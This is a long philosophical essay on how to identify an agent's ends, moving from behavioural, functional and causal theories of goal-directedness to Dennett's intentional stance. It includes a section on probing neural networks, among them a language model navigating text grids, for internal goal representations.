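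The pendulum still seems to pass, since it returns to the bottom however often one pushes it to the left or right. Nagel therefore added that the controlling variables must be independent of one another, a requirement that Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls "somewhat obscure". The idea is that the laws of physics allow the variables' values to occur in any combination. This is true of the blood. A damaged kidney might pass the same small amount of water whatever its owner drank, so when A and B do match, it is because of how the body is organised. In the pendulum, the force pulling the weight back along its arc is −mg sin θ, where m is the mass, g the strength of gravity and θ the angle of the string. By this law the angle fixes the force, so the weight of a pendulum that is pushed aside cannot fail to compensate.

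This requirement captures something important, since the possibility of failure was one of the signs of an end. But it is not clear that it can be stated without favouring the answer one wants. If we hold the structure of a healthy kidney fixed, physics determines how much water it will pass, just as it determines the force on the pendulum. The two variables are independent only if we imagine a different kidney, and it is not clear why we could not equally imagine a pendulum with a rusty pivot.

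One can also accept such cases as goal-directed. Tugby asks why we should not say that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed to a lower degree than a homing missile. The ball reliably returns to the bottom when it is moved within the bowl, but does not return if someone lifts it out. This view has few drawbacks if the aim is to compare how adaptable systems are. It is less attractive for identifying what an agent acts for, because everything that settles into a stable state would then be acting for something.

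Nagel defended a behavioural definition against the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a process is goal-directed if an internal program, such as a genetic one, guides it to an endpoint. Nagel's main objection was that nobody can observe the program, yet people reliably judge which processes have goals, so their judgements must rest on something else. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Plasticity and persistence might be excellent evidence of ends even if ends consist in something different.

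### The missing mouse and the bowl of cream

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two objections that have shaped the debate ever since. The example of a cat crouching in front of a mouse hole can illustrate both.

A cat may wait for a mouse when there is no mouse. On the 1943 definition, the cat's goal would have to be a final condition in which it stands in a definite relation to some other object. But the cat can't be correlated with a mouse that does not exist, and no signal can come from the mouse to guide it.

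On Braithwaite's theory, a cat's behaviour can be directed at catching a mouse even if there is no particular mouse, provided there is a pattern of ways in which such behaviour leads to that result. But Scheffler noted that to find such a pattern, an observer has to rely on the results of similar behaviour in the past. If cats that crouch at holes have often caught mice, the observer can attribute that goal to a cat now crouching at a hole. This method doesn't work for goals that are rarely or never reached. A badly adjusted torpedo that overshoots every ship is still target-seeking, but an observer has no past successes from which to infer its goal.

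If the theory dropped the demand for success and required only that the behaviour would lead to the result under suitable conditions, it would allow too many goals. A crouching cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, and would drink cream if a bowl of it appeared within range. Both patterns are real, and the crouching alone gives no basis for choosing between them. By the same reasoning, the cat is also waiting for a bird, and for anything else it would go after if it had the chance.

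A defender of the theory could accept this result and say that the cat's end is semantically underdetermined between mouse and cream. That is consistent, since if an end is just a pattern in behaviour and several patterns are present, nothing makes one of them the right one. But it is very hard to believe of this cat, because it has chosen to wait at a mouse hole, where it could get a mouse but not cream.

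### What the cat would do

Tugby (2024) argues in *The property of goal-directedness* that identifying the cat's goal by what it would do faces the same problem as attempts to define dispositions. A disposition is a property such as fragility, which a glass has even if nobody ever drops it. On the simplest definition, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. On the corresponding definition, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, adjusting its movements as necessary.

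C. B. Martin had found a counterexample to the simple definition of dispositions. A wire can be live even though no current would flow if a conductor touched it, because an attached device would cut the power at the instant of contact. Philosophers call such a device a fink. Tugby's fink for the cat is an owner who would offer it salmon at the moment the mouse came out. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, although it had been waiting for one until that moment.

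David Lewis tried to save the definition of dispositions by adding that the object must keep the relevant internal properties for long enough. For the cat, we would suppose that its psychological and physical condition stays the same while the mouse runs past. This deals with the salmon, but at a price for anyone who hoped to leave the inside of the cat out of the story. It also leaves two other sorts of counterexample:

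- An antidote blocks the result without changing the object. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent it by absorbing the radiation. Similarly, a bird of prey may be trying to kill, but live among prey whose confusing shadows always make it miss.
- A mimicker produces the result without the disposition. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile, but makes a noise when struck that so annoys a bystander that he tears it apart. Scheffler's cream works in the same way, since the cat would go after it as if it had been waiting for it.

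Adding that the result would follow "if there were no obstacles" does not fix the definition. Nobody can list all the possible obstacles, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the result, the definition means only that the result would occur unless something prevented it, which is true of every result.

Tugby does not claim to have proved that no definition of this kind can work, and some of the examples are less damaging than they look. Each assumes that the animal has a certain goal and then shows that its behaviour does not match. The parallel assumption that the wire is live is fair, because a physicist has other ways of establishing it. But if a bird has wounded its prey every time and would do so in all normal circumstances, a defender of the behavioural theory may simply deny that it is trying to kill. Even a failed definition can also be a good test. People find out whether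 glasses are fragile by striking them, even if finks show that fragility cannot be defined that way.

Tugby proposes that goal-directedness is a power, a real property of certain complex systems that is by its nature directed at a result, whether or not the result ever comes about. What the cat would do follows from this power rather than defining it. The cat can therefore seek a mouse that isn't there, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, though Tugby concedes that impossible goals may still be a problem. If the cat has a power directed at mice rather than at food in general, there is a fact about its end, but an observer can still discover it only by watching what the cat does.

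### Behaviour that occurs because of its results

Scheffler's cat would drink cream, but it is not crouching at the hole because of cream. Cats would presumably not crouch at holes if this never led to mice, but they do it even though it never leads to cream. This suggests that the explanation of the behaviour matters more than its pattern.

Charles Taylor had made explanation central in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). On his account, behaviour is directed at a goal if it occurs because the situation requires it for that goal to come about. Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, names Taylor and Larry Wright as notable exceptions in a literature that mostly tried to eliminate words such as "purpose". Taylor kept teleological explanation and treated whether it fits animals and people as an empirical question.

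"Required" is too strong, because a cat can usually crouch on either side of the hole, and neither position is required. For people, one might add a reference to their beliefs. Malcolm's *The Conceivability of Mechanism* gives a general form of purposive explanation in which a creature that has a goal, and believes a certain behaviour is required for it, will produce that behaviour. This may be right for people, but it makes the account refer to a mind again.

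Wright's *Teleological Explanations* (1976) weakens the requirement instead. A creature does B for the sake of G if and only if:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Effects that are not ends can meet the first condition but not the second. Pumping tends to fill the cistern, make clicks and move a shadow across the rockery, but the man at the pump does not pump because it makes clicks. Neither condition requires a result to cause earlier behaviour, because the behaviour already has the tendency before any result comes about.

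The two conditions give the right result for the cat. Crouching at mouse holes can tend to lead to mice even when this hole is empty, so the missing mouse is not a problem. Crouching at mouse holes does not tend to produce cream, so the cream fails the first condition. If the cat's owner regularly rewarded it with cream for guarding the hole, the cream might meet both conditions, but then it would be reasonable to say that the cat was after the cream. The conditions also exclude the ball in the bowl, without appealing to independent variables. The ball rolls because of the slope it is on, not because rolling gets it to the bottom of the bowl, and it would roll in the same way off the edge of a table.

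Wright's conditions do not specify how a tendency influences behaviour. In people it is often through a belief. The man pumps because he thinks pumping will fill the cistern. In other animals it may be through learning, as when a rat keeps pressing a lever because pressing has led to food. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* argues that some learned behaviour of this sort is goal-directed on Wright's analysis, though it also finds that common-sense judgements about certain cases suggest that goal-directedness is closely connected with belief and desire.

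Critics soon found things that meet both conditions but have no ends. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who goes to mend a leaking hose full of poisonous gas, breathes the gas and falls unconscious. The hose goes on leaking because the leak has knocked out the only person who could stop it, but it does not leak in order to knock him out. Mark Bedau discussed a stick that floats down a stream and lodges against a rock, where the backwash it creates keeps it pinned. The stick goes on creating the backwash because the backwash holds it in place, but it does not do so in order to stay there.

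A behaviour can have an end even if it began by accident. A bored man at a lecture may begin tapping his foot by accident, notice that it keeps him awake, and carry on for that reason. He is then tapping in order to stay awake. So we can't exclude the leak and the backwash, which also began by accident, by requiring a tendency to explain why a behaviour starts as well as why it continues. Bedau drew a different lesson, that an end must also be good in some way. This would exclude both cases, because the leak does the hose no good and nothing is good or bad for a stick. But it would also bring back something like the condition of Aristotle's that Huoranszki drops, and with it the problem of people who act for ends that do nobody any good.

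A case in which the first condition fails is more awkward for Wright. Suppose the man at the pump has mistaken powdered chalk for poison, so his pumping has no tendency to kill anyone. He is still pumping in order to kill the party chiefs, and the obvious explanation is that he believes the water is deadly. One could reply that pumping poisoned water is the kind of behaviour that tends to kill, but he is not pumping poisoned water. At least for creatures that can be wrong about what their behaviour leads to, the belief seems to matter rather than the actual tendency.

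### Selected effects

In biology, natural selection can explain how a trait comes to exist because of what it does. Wright proposed in 1973, in a passage Tugby quotes, that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. There are hearts today because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. The noise played no part in this, so the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise. Philosophers call a function of this kind a selected effect, and the selected-effects account of function is the dominant one in the philosophy of biology. It also explains how something can malfunction. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, since it belongs to a line of hearts that exist because they pumped.

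The selected-effects account identifies a trait's function by its history, whereas Nagel relied on present behaviour. An observer who saw only what a trait does today could therefore get its function wrong in two ways. The trait may no longer do what it was selected for, as is perhaps true of the eyes of fish that live in the dark. Or it may do something useful for which it was never selected. Boorse's example is the sea turtle, which digs holes for its eggs with its flippers. He thinks digging is surely a function of the flippers, whatever they originally evolved for. A defender of selected effects could reply that turtles that dug well have left more young, so selection has since helped to keep the flippers as they are, but this would not cover the first turtles to dig. Tugby takes such cases to show that selected effects are an important kind of function but not the only kind, and many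 who are sympathetic to the selectionist account agree.

A behaviour's function can also differ from its goal. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that move up and down over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that they move to keep the light around them roughly constant, which he took to be their goal. But he thought the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply steady, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that goal and function can differ when one is merely correlated with the other.

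He is more doubtful when one result leads to another. If a behaviour brings about g, and g brings about a benefit c, then selection favoured the behaviour for producing g as much as for producing c. Calling one of these results "the" function is partly a matter of convention, and the same is probably true of "the" goal. A cat that catches mice also gets food and stays alive, and its ancestors passed on the habit of crouching because it led to all three. Natural selection therefore rules out the cream as the goal, but it doesn't settle whether the goal is catching the mouse or getting food. Philosophers have debated the same difficulty for decades, using the example of a frog that snaps at a fly.

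### Markers and mistakes

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) examine goal-directed behaviour through the ways it can go wrong. An animal has to act at the right time, aim at the right things and stop when it has done enough. Hill and colleagues argue that an account describing only plasticity and persistence leaves out these requirements. They also argue that organisms meet them by responding to markers. A marker is a physical sign of an object or event that may call for action, and is distinct from that object or event.

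Blood clotting is their main example. Its goal is to prevent a dangerous loss of blood after an injury, but the platelets that start a clot cannot detect injuries. They respond to a repeated sequence of three amino acids on collagen, a protein that they reliably encounter when a blood vessel tears. A fatty deposit in an artery wall can have the same sequence. The platelets then form a clot where there is no injury, and may block the artery.

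Markers stop behaviour as well as start it. An animal eats to supply its tissues with nutrients, but these can take hours to arrive. If it went on eating until they did, it would eat far too much, so it stops in response to other things, including the stretching of its stomach. The animal does not eat in order to stretch its stomach, so its end should not be identified with whatever makes it stop.

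Applied to Scheffler's cat, the idea removes much of the mystery of the missing mouse. The cat does not need a signal from a mouse. It needs only a marker, such as a smell or the sight of a hole, and the marker can be there when the mouse is not. Its crouching is still for the sake of catching a mouse, because the marker is useful to cats only in so far as it goes with mice. Waiting at an empty hole is then a mistake of the same general kind as clotting in an uninjured artery. (Strictly, Hill and colleagues define a marker by reference to an entity towards which the behaviour is directed. Where there is no such entity, we have to take this to mean a kind of thing rather than a particular one.)

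This works only if we have some independent way of knowing what the goal is. If the cat were after the smell, waiting at the empty hole would not be a mistake. An objection that Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy made to Nagel raises the same problem. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells with all its usual adaptability, so Nagel would apparently have to say that destroying the body is its goal. Hill and colleagues answer that its goal is still to destroy infections, and that it has gone astray because it cannot distinguish the markers on the body's cells from those on an infectious agent. This is surely right, but it depends on the assumption that the immune system is there to help keep the organism alive, not on how the system behaves during the disease.

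That assumption is hard to dispute for clotting and immunity, which is why Hill and colleagues begin from survival goals. It is less helpful for deciding whether the cat's end is a mouse, a meal or prey in general, since any of these would keep it alive. It doesn't help identify the end of the man at the pump, because his survival does not depend on the death of the party chiefs.

Learning sometimes helps an observer tell a marker from a goal. The worm *C. elegans* finds the bacteria it eats by smell, but some harmful bacteria smell like food. Worms that are at first attracted to the smell of these bacteria learn from experience to avoid it. The smell has not changed, so it was probably not their goal. Wright's plankton are harder to interpret. He took constant light to be their goal, but on the view of Hill and colleagues it might equally be a marker for safety from predators. Moving the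 lamps shows that the plankton respond to light, but both accounts predict this. If the plankton cannot learn to change their response, further experiments with the lamps will not show which account is right.

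## Intention as an internal state that causes action

Tugby asks what a baby's crying is for when he cries in the night but his parents are in a deep sleep and nobody comes. It could be for milk, play or a cuddle, but since none of these followed, the behaviour gives no reason to choose one over the others. The natural reply is that it depends on what the baby wanted. Similarly, the man who pumps powdered chalk, believing it is poison, seems to be trying to kill the party chiefs because of what he believes and wants, regardless of what pumping chalk tends to do.

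If intention is an internal state that causes action, an agent's ends depend on that state, and behaviour is only evidence of it. Two agents could then behave in exactly the same way for different ends.

### Having a reason and acting for it

Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) gives the best-known argument for this view. On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a belief and a "pro attitude", which can be a want, a feeling of duty or even a passing fancy. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. In doing so, he unknowingly alerts a prowler. His reason explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, although these are one action under two descriptions.

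*Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, recounts that many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes of anything. They thought that a reason explains an action by showing how it made sense to the agent. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but argued that it was not enough:

1. An agent can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason.
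2. The reason he did not act on makes the action look just as sensible, so making sense cannot be what distinguishes the reason he did act on.
3. The difference is that he acted because he had the one reason and not because he had the other.
4. The only promising account of this "because" is that the reason caused the action.

Someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not act for that reason. Davidson illustrates this with an example from the philosopher A. I. Melden. A driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, and he raises his arm. All of this could be true even if he was only waving to a friend. Davidson concludes that the driver acted for the reason that caused him to raise his arm. This conclusion is less secure than the problem, since it depends on there being no better account of "because", and Davidson himself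 defended it as the best option "failing a satisfactory alternative".

The argument matters for identifying ends because people often have more than one reason. In another of Davidson's examples, someone who is poisoning Charles wants to save him pain and also wants him out of the way. The dose and the death would be the same with either motive. The man at the pump might likewise hate the party chiefs and also need his wages. An observer with a complete list of his beliefs and wants would know that he had both reasons, but not whether he was pumping for the money, for the deaths or for both. On Davidson's view, the answer depends on a further fact about which of the wants caused him to pump. If both did, he has two ends.

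This further fact is hard to establish. Davidson denied that anyone could turn rough generalisations about reasons into laws that predict actions accurately, since an agent usually weighs many reasons and the generalisations do not specify how. He thought that causes require laws, but that the laws behind an action might use quite different concepts, such as those of physics or neurology. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another, nobody should expect a law about events reported on page 5. Similarly, hatred can have made the man pump even if no rule connects hatred with pumping, but then an observer has no rule to apply in identifying the cause.

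### Woodfield's account of goals

Davidson was concerned with people, but in *Teleology* (1976) Andrew Woodfield gave a similar account of goal-directed behaviour in general, which Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983) set out in a review. He first tried to do without inner states, by requiring that the behaviour be flexible and that its goal be something that normally benefits the animal. He gave this up because of an imaginary calf whose genetic abnormality makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. The calf is trying to suck the tail even though doing so does it no good.

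Woodfield's own analysis refers to wants and beliefs. If Peter took an antibiotic in order to cure his flu, then:

- Peter wanted to cure his flu and believed that taking an antibiotic would help.
- This want and belief started and sustained a want to take an antibiotic.
- That further want combined with a belief that the time was right, and gave rise to an internal state.
- The internal state controlled his taking of the antibiotic.

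Peter took an antibiotic in order to get better, even though antibiotics do not work against flu, which is viral. Like the powdered chalk, this example is a problem for Wright's theory but not for the theory that intentions are internal states that cause actions.

The analysis seems to exclude simple animals, which may have no wants or beliefs. Woodfield therefore allowed that internal states analogous to wants and beliefs could also produce goal-directed behaviour. But it is unclear what would make a state inside a spider analogous to a want for a web. If the state counts as analogous because it produces behaviour directed at building a web, the theory defines the state by the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accept the analysis but complain that wanting and believing may be just as problematic as having a goal. One response is to reverse the order of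 explanation. According to a review of Mark Okrent's *Rational Animals* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Okrent holds that an entity can be goal-directed without any such internal states, and that thoughts' ability to be about things is rooted in goal-directed behaviour.

### Intentions as plans

In 1963 Davidson thought that "the intention with which" someone acts did not refer to any state. On this view, saying that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother only describes his going to church more fully. Davidson later changed his mind because someone can intend to build a squirrel house without ever doing anything about it. In that case there is no action to describe more fully, so the intention must be a state of some kind. He saw no reason to deny that the same state is present when the person does start building.

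Bratman's theory, which supplied the three marks that distinguished the two bombers, gives intention a distinct role in planning. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, so they settle some questions in advance. An intention is a plan, or part of one, and it commits the agent in ways that a want does not. A woman may want to go to two parties on the same evening, but she cannot sensibly intend to go to both if she knows they clash. Once she has decided on one, she works out how to get there, turns down conflicting invitations, and does not reconsider unless something important changes.

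Bratman's own example of a video game suggests that an observer could discover all of an agent's plans without discovering all of the agent's ends. An ambidextrous man plays two games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but he thinks that trying for both gives him the best chance of hitting one. Suppose he hits the first target through skill. He has surely hit it intentionally. But if he had intended to hit it, he would by the same reasoning have intended to hit the other target too, and he knew that he couldn't do both. Since he is not being irrational, Bratman concludes that he did not intend to hit either target in particular. Yet he moved each hand in order to hit the target in that hand's game. People can therefore act in order to bring about results that they do not plan on, in Bratman's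 sense.

### Deviant causal chains

Even if acting for a reason requires that the reason cause the action, causation is not sufficient. Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The belief and the want so unnerve him that he loosens his hold. They gave him a reason to let go, in the thin sense that he had something to gain by it, and they caused him to let go. But he did not let go intentionally, and so he did not do it in order to be rid of the weight. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

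Requiring the reason to cause the action "in the right way" would exclude such cases, but the right way still has to be specified. David Armstrong suggested that events must unfold roughly as the agent had reasoned they would. This excludes Daniel Bennett's example, in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The gunman had reasoned that the bullet would kill the victim. Armstrong's condition doesn't exclude the climber's case, which goes wrong between his want and the movement of his hand. People don't usually have a plan for how their wants will move their muscles, so the climber's loss of nerve doesn't depart from any plan.

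A more promising repair is to consider what happens during the action as well as before it. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that people act when they guide their movements as they make them, and Woodfield's analysis includes an internal state that controls the behaviour. If the rope had caught on the climber's glove, a man who was letting go on purpose would have shaken it free, but one who had merely lost his nerve would not. A lack of guidance therefore seems to be the right diagnosis of the case. This account is also useful to an observer, because such corrections are often visible.

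It is less successful as a definition. Some actions, such as snapping one's fingers, are too quick to allow much correction. And to guide a movement is to adjust it towards something, which sounds much like moving for the sake of an end. Huoranszki argues that nobody can say which causal chains are of the appropriate sort without mentioning ends, and cites Davidson's later admission that these causal notions alone cannot explain what makes an action intentional. Davidson had already written that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action, but he did not think this refuted the causal theory, and he was right. The reasons people act for may always play a causal role, even if acting for a reason cannot be defined in causal terms.

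### Ends without inner causes

One objection starts from how people know their own intentions. Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record does not match the basket, the mistake is in the record, but if the man's list does not match because he picked up the wrong thing, the mistake is in what he did. An agent's knowledge of what he is doing resembles the shopping list, in that he does not get it by observing what he does. People usually learn about causes by observation or from repeated experience, so some philosophers concluded that what agents know without observation cannot be a fact about causes.

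Davidson replied that the conclusion does not follow. People can know that one event caused another without inferring it from many similar cases, and they may know their own reasons without evidence, as they know their own pains. He added that they can also be wrong about their reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may sincerely believe that he is doing it to save Charles pain when he really wants him out of the way. This is one of the better arguments for the causal view, because there must be something that such a person is mistaken about, and it is plausibly which motive moved him.

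George Wilson's *The Intentionality of Human Action* (1989) and Scott Sehon's *Teleological Realism* (2005) reject the causal view more directly. They hold that "he pumped in order to kill them" describes what the pumping was directed at, and is not an indirect way of stating its cause. On Sehon's account, we identify the end of someone's behaviour by asking which end makes the most rational sense of what he did and what he would have done in other circumstances. For example, if the man would have stopped pumping once his wages stopped, he was pumping for the money.

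Causalists can accept all of this as a method but deny that it shows what acting for an end consists in. They will say that the man would have stopped pumping without the wages because the prospect of them kept him going. They can also offer a counterexample. Suppose that today he is pumping only for his wages, but that if they stopped he would remember how much he hates the party chiefs and carry on. Judging his end today by what he would do without the wages then gives the wrong answer, while the causal theory gives the right one. A non-causal teleologist could look at a wider range of circumstances, or deny that there is any fact about which motive he is acting on today. The first reply may not cover every case, and the second gives up Davidson's distinction, which most people find hard to do without.

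Alfred Mele has a different objection to Sehon. He imagines Martians who take control of a man's body and move it just as the man plans to move it. The movements make sense given the man's ends, and would have been different if his ends had been different, but he does not seem to be acting. This is a strong case against Sehon, but it is also awkward for causalists, because the man's plan does cause his movements, by way of the Martians.

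Grigore (2025) discusses another non-causal account, proposed by Arthur Collins, in *Explaining Actions*. Collins compares an agent to a thermostat or a helmsman, making corrections to compensate for something lacking. Grigore objects that the theory needs a clearer account of what counts as compensating. The man at the pump compensates for both a shortage of money and an excess of party chiefs with the same strokes, so calling his action compensation does not identify his end. The causal view is still dominant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

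### Asking the agent

If ends depend on inner states that agents usually know without evidence, asking agents should be the easiest way to identify their ends, but their answers may be unreliable. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) contains the best-known evidence for this. In one study, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The share of shoppers choosing each pair rose from left to right: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. When the experimenters asked for their reasons, the shoppers mentioned qualities such as knit and sheerness. None mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost all denied that it could have mattered.

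Critics have questioned whether this was a fair test. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that some of the influences Nisbett and Wilson studied show up only in comparisons across many people, which no participant could see. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position was probably not the immediate cause of the choices. If people look at the stockings from left to right, and prefer each new pair whenever it seems at least as good as the one before, they will tend to choose a pair on the right. A shopper who followed this rule would be correct to deny that she chose a pair because of its position.

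The study also provides little evidence about whether people know their own ends. The shoppers were trying to pick the best stockings, not the right-hand pair, and nothing in the results suggests that they were mistaken about this aim. Perhaps a pair's position made its knit look finer, and the belief that it was finer caused the choice. In that case the shoppers gave their real reasons but did not know where those reasons had come from. A better test would resemble the poisoning of Charles, with two motives that both make sense of the action and an independent way to tell which one caused it. At most, the study shows that people can offer a plausible explanation without noticing that they have left something out.

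### Why the inside may not be enough

An observer who distrusts an agent's answers could examine its internal states instead, but these may not reveal what the agent wants, because what a state is about can depend on things outside the agent. Philosophers call this view externalism about content. In Hilary Putnam's 1975 example, a distant planet is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition. A thirsty person on Earth wants water, while her double on the other planet, who has never come across water, wants the other liquid. A scan of their brains would show no relevant difference between them.

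Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a mouse that learns to search a maze for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They conclude that an agent's goal need not be completely encoded inside the agent. They also give the examples of a therapist who tells a client that she is really searching for recognition, and an astronaut who thinks she is on her way to the Evening Star when she is on her way to Venus.

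Of these examples, only the mouse is a good case for externalism. The astronaut is mistaken only about descriptions, much as Oedipus was, because the Evening Star is Venus. The client's wish for recognition may be entirely inside her, although she hasn't noticed it. Even with the mouse, one could say that its goal is something yellow and that cheese is merely what it usually finds. To prefer "cheese", one has to appeal to the mouse's history and say that it searches for yellow things because doing so has led to cheese. Externalism therefore limits what an observer could learn from a perfect scan, but it does not imply that there is no fact to learn. Someone who knew the mouse's surroundings and past as well as its brain might still be able to identify its end.

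### Looking for goals inside artificial networks

Artificial neural networks are convenient for testing how much an agent's internals reveal about its goals, because researchers can read every number in them. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups that a straight line could separate, but the points came from a different distribution in each task. Rajcic and Søgaard then used a second classifier to try to identify each network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard attribute this to goals being "multiply realisable", meaning that so many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal that no common sign of it remains.

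They acknowledge that the failure may be due to the classifiers they used, and there is good reason to suspect this. A linear network, however many layers it has, computes only weighted sums of its inputs, and anyone with its weights can work out those sums. If the two tasks call for different dividing lines, the difference must be in the weights. One could also run each network on points from both tasks and see which task's points it sorts better. A classifier that misses the difference shows that the goal is hard to read off the raw weights, but doesn't show that it is absent.

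It is also doubtful that sorting points is a goal. A trained network of this kind receives a point, produces a label and stops. It does not try again if the label is wrong or change its approach when something gets in its way, so its behaviour has neither the persistence nor the plasticity that Nagel looked for. Its weights were kept because they reduced errors during training, which is a reason to call sorting its function, as pumping blood is a heart's. A mouse's steps through a maze change what it meets next and together bring it closer to the cheese, even if the mouse also does nothing but turn inputs into outputs, one step at a time. The experiment has no counterpart to this, so we can learn little from it about whether the mouse's goal could be found in its brain.

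In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined one network, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, acting in many situations. They gave it a text map of a grid with walls and told it to move one square at a time to a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

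The model also picked up the key in 17% of runs when there was no door for it to open, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only a run in which the model collected the key could not tell whether the key was a means to the goal square, a distraction, or a second end.

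They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to decode a map of the grid from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. The best probe identified the contents of about 70% of the squares correctly and could usually place the model's own position and the goal to within about two squares. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, about 58% were correct on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

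That inference is reasonable but not very strong. There are only four possible moves, and two of them are often equally good, so some mistakes will look optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, with about 87% of them optimal on the real grid. After the model had finished reasoning, another probe could read its next move from its activations 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the probe recovered sequences of five moves only about 7% of the time at best.

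Finding the goal square's location with a probe does not show that the model is trying to reach it, because a model that was trying to avoid the square, or whose only task was to describe the grid, would also need to represent its location. Showing that the information guides the moves requires changing it and seeing whether the moves change. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing activations with others taken from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the parts of the input that describe the grid or come immediately before the move. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model may store the information in several places, so that altering one copy makes no difference, or the probes may have found a record of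 the goal that the model does not use when it moves. Davidson's question about the man with two motives therefore arises here too, because finding a state inside the agent that fits the action does not show that the agent acted on it.

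## Ends as the attributions that best predict behaviour

Someone playing against a chess computer expects it to protect its queen because they assume it is trying to win. This prediction is usually right, and making it requires no knowledge of the machine's circuits. Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and wants. On this view, an agent has an end if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing that end and suitable beliefs to it. The observer does not need to find a corresponding state inside the agent or show that the agent acted on it.

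### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to whatever the thing is made of. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designers meant it to, which is how people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance has four steps:

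1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe. As a rule, this is whatever is true, relevant to its interests and possible for it to have learned.
3. Work out what it ought to want, starting with such things as food, comfort and survival, and adding whatever it believes to be a means to them.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

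Attributing an unusual want to someone requires a special reason. An observer would not normally suppose that a man at a pump wants to kill a household, but might after overhearing him with the poisoner. The observer can then predict that if the pump handle breaks, the man will mend it or look for a bucket, and that if he hears the house is empty, he will stop.

The method can seem to apply to too many things. Dennett imagines attributing to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because anyone making the attribution already knows what it will do and chooses its beliefs and desires to fit.

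A thermostat is a borderline case. It turns the boiler off when it "believes" the room is warm enough, and Dennett thinks it differs from a person only in degree. But its end is not very specific, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. (He later made a similar point about a coin-operated machine moved to another country.) Suppose engineers gave it eyes to notice people shivering, and let it buy fuel and check the windows for draughts. It could then do fewer other jobs, and there would be more reason to say that it was trying to keep this room warm. The more ways an agent has of sensing and acting, the more specific the ends an observer can attribute to it.

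### The Martian and real patterns

If having an end depends on being predictable in this way, it might seem to depend on who is predicting. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They predict every human movement from physics alone, which raises the question of whether people have any ends from the Martians' point of view.

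Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not see that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest in which a human overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking someone who is bringing the boss to dinner to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one with a bottle. A Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a crash five miles away, and would find it inexplicable that the human succeeded without those calculations.

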